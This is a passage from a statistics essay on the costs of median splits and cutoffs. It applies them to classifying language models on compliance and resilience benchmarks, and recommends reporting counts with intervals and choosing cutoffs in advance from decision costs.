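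The loss is larger when the cutoff is away from the middle. At one standard deviation from the mean, the correlation falls to 66 per cent of its original size, and the study needs 2.3 times as many cases. Three equal classes, coded 1, 2 and 3, keep 89 per cent of the correlation if the researcher leaves the middle class in the analysis.

MacCallum and colleagues also reject the argument that even a rough measure can be trusted to separate high from low. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences. They show that a median split lowers a reliability of 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how one defines the true score after the split. Much of this loss comes from cases near the median, because a small error can move them to the other class.

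Splitting two correlated scores can also create a false finding. In an example by MacCallum and colleagues with 100 cases, two scores had a correlation of 0.5. The first predicted the outcome, and the second added nothing to the prediction. After both were split at the median, the second appeared to matter (p = 0.02), because its label recovered some of the information lost by splitting the first. A researcher who predicts an outcome from the letters of a temperament code could make the same mistake whenever two of the axes are correlated.

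### A defence of the median split

Iacobucci and colleagues accept that a split weakens correlations, but suggest that researchers can compensate with larger samples. Their main argument concerns false findings. They simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, with 10,000 samples of each, and split one of two predictors. The split did not distort the estimated effect of the other predictor when the two were uncorrelated, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.242 on average when their correlation was 0.5. They consider this increase small.

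Iacobucci and colleagues concluded that a median split is legitimate when the other factor is assigned at random, as in most experiments. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues disputed the reasoning in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) and reported technical errors in the simulations. Iacobucci and colleagues maintained in their reply, *The median split* (2015), that splits are acceptable when the predictors are uncorrelated.

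This defence could cover an experiment that randomly assigns polite or hostile users to high- and low-Compliance models, because the split would not make the users' tone look important when it isn't. But the advice to collect a larger sample is hard to follow with language models. There are few independent ones, and finding another 18 is much harder than recruiting another 18 people for a consumer study.

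### When the difference may be one of kind

De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, say that members of a real category must be alike and must differ from members of other categories in kind, not only in degree.

The base version of llama3.1 does not clearly meet the second condition, because its difference from the other models looks more like one of degree than of kind. Its low Resilience score is an average of very different results. It kept 17 per cent of its normal quality when overloaded, 45 per cent when given contradictory information and 100 per cent when given false premises. Deepseek-r1 is an intermediate case, with the same pattern in a milder form (51, 79 and 97 per cent), while the other eight models all kept at least 94 per cent under overload. The base model does differ in kind in its training,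 but no cutoff is needed to establish that.

MacCallum and colleagues allow a split in two rare situations. In the first, a statistical test designed to detect categories has shown two groups and a clear dividing point. In the second, many observations share an extreme value, as when most people in a survey smoke no cigarettes. The four models that never reversed an opinion on Jeong's Compliance axis resemble the non-smokers, but the comparison is weak, because a model with no reversals in ten scenarios might still reverse its opinion in the eleventh. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model reverses its opinion less than 1 per cent of the time, a researcher would need 299 independent scenarios without a reversal.

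In *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, Streiner (2002) also accepts splitting scores into two groups when the relation between score and outcome is nonlinear. MacCallum and colleagues disagree, because two groups cannot show the shape of a curve. Their objection is convincing unless the outcome changes abruptly at the cutoff.

### Logical boundaries

Some cutoffs mark a change in what a score means. In Cacioli's screen, a contrast of zero separates useful signals from misleading ones. The cutoff of 0.50 for withdrawn correct answers is less compelling. A model above it withdraws most of its correct answers, but a developer would hardly notice the difference between 49 and 51 per cent.

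A model can also pass a cutoff set by logic and still be of little use. When Cacioli counted stated confidence of 95 or more as high, Gemma 3 12B passed the screen, although its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 50.5 per cent of the time. Passing means only that this division into high and low confidence separates right from wrong answers better than chance.

The point that separates high from low confidence should come from the intended use. With that point set at 50, 24 of 33 models were Invalid, but with it set between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. Cacioli advises choosing one point in advance, ideally the threshold the deployed system will use, because trying several gives a worthless signal more chances to pass.

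### Cutoffs from the costs of two errors

Suppose a shop wants a model to handle refund requests, and some customers argue when the model correctly refuses. It costs $6 to have an employee review such a conversation and prevent a mistake. If nobody reviews it and the model grants the refund, the shop loses $40.

The shop can make two errors. Reviewing a conversation in which the model would have held firm wastes $6. Failing to review one in which it gives way costs $40 instead of $6, a net loss of $34. The best cutoff for the model's flip rate is the first cost divided by the sum of the two:

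6 / (6 + 34) = 0.15

The shop should let the model work alone below the cutoff of 0.15 and have an employee review the disputed conversations above it. If a wrong refund costs only $10, the net loss is $4 and the cutoff rises to 6/(6 + 4) = 0.60.

The table applies both cutoffs to the results on Jeong's Compliance axis. The estimated flip rate is the posterior mean from the earlier Bayesian calculation. With ten scenarios, this is the number of reversals plus one, divided by twelve.

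| Reversals in ten scenarios | Estimated flip rate | Expected loss without review, $40 refund | Expected loss without review, $10 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | $3.33 | $0.83 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $13.33 | $3.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| 7 | 0.67 | $26.67 | $6.67 |
| 10 | 0.92 | $36.67 | $9.17 |

Only the four models without a reversal cost less than the $6 review when refunds are $40, but seven of the ten do when refunds are $10. Jeong's upper Compliance cutoff happens to match the second shop's, but the lower one isn't useful to either shop.

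Even a correct calculation could lead to the wrong choice, because the shop's customers may use different arguments from those in Jeong's test prompts. The prompts challenged the model's opinions, whereas a customer might state a false fact about an order. Jeong found that a model can have one of these weaknesses without the other. Gemma2 gave up its opinion in every scenario but scored 0.93 when given false premises, while qwen3 never gave up an opinion but had the lowest score on false premises, 0.81. The false-premise score might therefore be more useful for this shop.

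If a decision depends on several scores, the researcher should combine them before setting a cutoff. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) recommends this order for medicine. It accepts that doctors need risk groups, but recommends calculating each patient's risk from the full measurements first and dividing patients only at the last step. A developer could estimate the total cost of using each model and then compare it with the budget, instead of requiring a particular letter on each axis.

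Searching for the cutoff that best predicts an outcome does not avoid the problem, even if the outcome is separate from the score. Royston and colleagues report that this search raises the false-positive rate from the nominal 5 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. Using data on 207 patients with a liver disease, they split the sample in two 50 times and looked for the best age cutoff in each half. In 41 of the 50 splits, one half gave a cutoff near 52 and the other near 65, so whether a 60-year-old patient was classed as old depended on which half was used.

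### Norms from a separate group

Doctors often call a measurement high if it exceeds the upper limit of the range found in healthy people. Royston and colleagues list this as one way to choose a cutoff.

A norm for language models, such as the top tenth of a reference group, requires a large group. If the cutoff is the second-highest score among 20 independent models, the 95 per cent interval for the share of the wider population above it is 1 to 25 per cent. If it is the tenth-highest among 100, the interval is 5 to 16 per cent.

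Norms also depend on which models are in the group. Cacioli warns that norms from one population can misclassify another, and recommends comparing models within a family as well as across families. The four Gemini models kept between 86 and 96 per cent of their wrong answers. In a reference group of such models, a model that kept 90 per cent of its wrong answers would be normal, but it would still give poor warning of its errors. A norm shows whether a score is unusual, but the user still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

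All three kinds of cutoff avoid circularity only if the researcher chose them before seeing the scores. It is easy to find a reason afterwards; for example, a researcher who had seen the widest gap on the Sociality axis could defend 0.25 as a natural boundary because it is one quarter. A dated, public record of the cutoff and the reason for it is much better evidence that the researcher chose the cutoff first than a plausible explanation in the final paper.

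### Three ways to report five reversals in ten

Both llama3.1 and gemma3 reversed their opinion in five of ten scenarios. A researcher could report this result in three ways.

| Form of report | Result |
|---|---|
| Class label | Mixed |
| Score with its interval | 0.50 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.76) |
| Probability of each class (rounded) | Independent 8%, Mixed 68%, Guided 25% |

The label is the easiest to remember, but it is useful only to someone whose own cutoff is close to one of Jeong's. A company that needs a flip rate below 0.45 can't tell from "Mixed" whether the model is suitable. The label also doesn't show how little evidence there is.

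The score and its interval can be used with any cutoff. They show that the model's true rate could be well above or below 0.45, so the company needs more scenarios before it decides.

The probabilities keep the convenience of classes and show how uncertain the label is. If the model had reversed its opinion in 50 of 100 scenarios, the label would still be Mixed, but the probability of that label would rise from 68 to about 98 per cent. Like the label, the probabilities depend on the cutoffs. Each is the chance that the model's true rate falls within the range set for a class, not that the model belongs to a natural kind.

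These probabilities also depend on what the researcher assumed before the test. If the researcher had expected fairly firm models, and had given this expectation the weight of two extra scenarios without a reversal, the probability of Guided would fall from 25 to 10 per cent and that of Independent would rise from 8 to 17 per cent.

The best basic report therefore gives the count, five of ten, with the score and its interval. Readers can work out the other forms from these using their own cutoffs and assumptions. Jeong already publishes the scores beside the codes, so adding the number of scenarios and an interval would take little extra space.

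### Whether the class predicts better than the score

Classes are worth keeping as a scientific claim if they predict a separate outcome better than the continuous score does. Royston and colleagues made this comparison in the liver data, where they predicted survival from age, bilirubin (a substance in the blood) and other patient information.

| Treatment of age and bilirubin | Variation in survival explained |
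|---|---|
| Split at the median | 46.5% |
| Split at the "optimal" cutoff | 49.4% |
| Kept continuous | 60.8% |

The continuous version performed clearly better, although Royston and colleagues note that the figures are slightly too high because they chose the models using the same data. Its advantage in ranking patients by risk was smaller (0.81 against 0.77 to 0.78). The fitted curves for bilirubin showed no jump at the supposedly optimal cutoff.

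A label can predict an outcome better than the score does if the classes are real and far enough apart. Suppose two classes are equally common, the scores in each follow a bell curve, and the outcome depends only on the class. The table shows how strongly true class membership correlates with the score and with a label from a cutoff halfway between the classes.

| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Score | Label |
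|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The label predicts the outcome better than the score does when the distance is above about 2.4. Below that, the score predicts better even though the classes are real, because the cutoff puts too many cases on the wrong side. A class may therefore exist even when its label predicts the outcome less well than the score.

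The table uses a straight-line relation between score and prediction, which biases the comparison in favour of the label. If the outcome rises along a smooth curve, the label can improve on a straight line even when there are no classes, so the researcher should compare the label with a curve. With unlimited data, the label could never predict better than every possible curve, since a steep enough curve would reproduce the step at the cutoff. The classes would be supported if a step at the frozen cutoff both predicted new models at least as well as a smooth curve and left little or no relation between score and outcome within each class. The second condition corresponds to De Boeck and colleagues' requirement that members of a category be alike.

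In small samples, a label can by chance correlate more strongly with another variable than the score it was made from. MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases from data with no classes. A median split raised the observed correlation in 24 per cent of samples when the true correlation was 0.3, and in 10 per cent when it was 0.5. Extrapolated to ten models, their results imply that the label would have the stronger correlation in more than a quarter of samples, even at a true correlation of 0.5.
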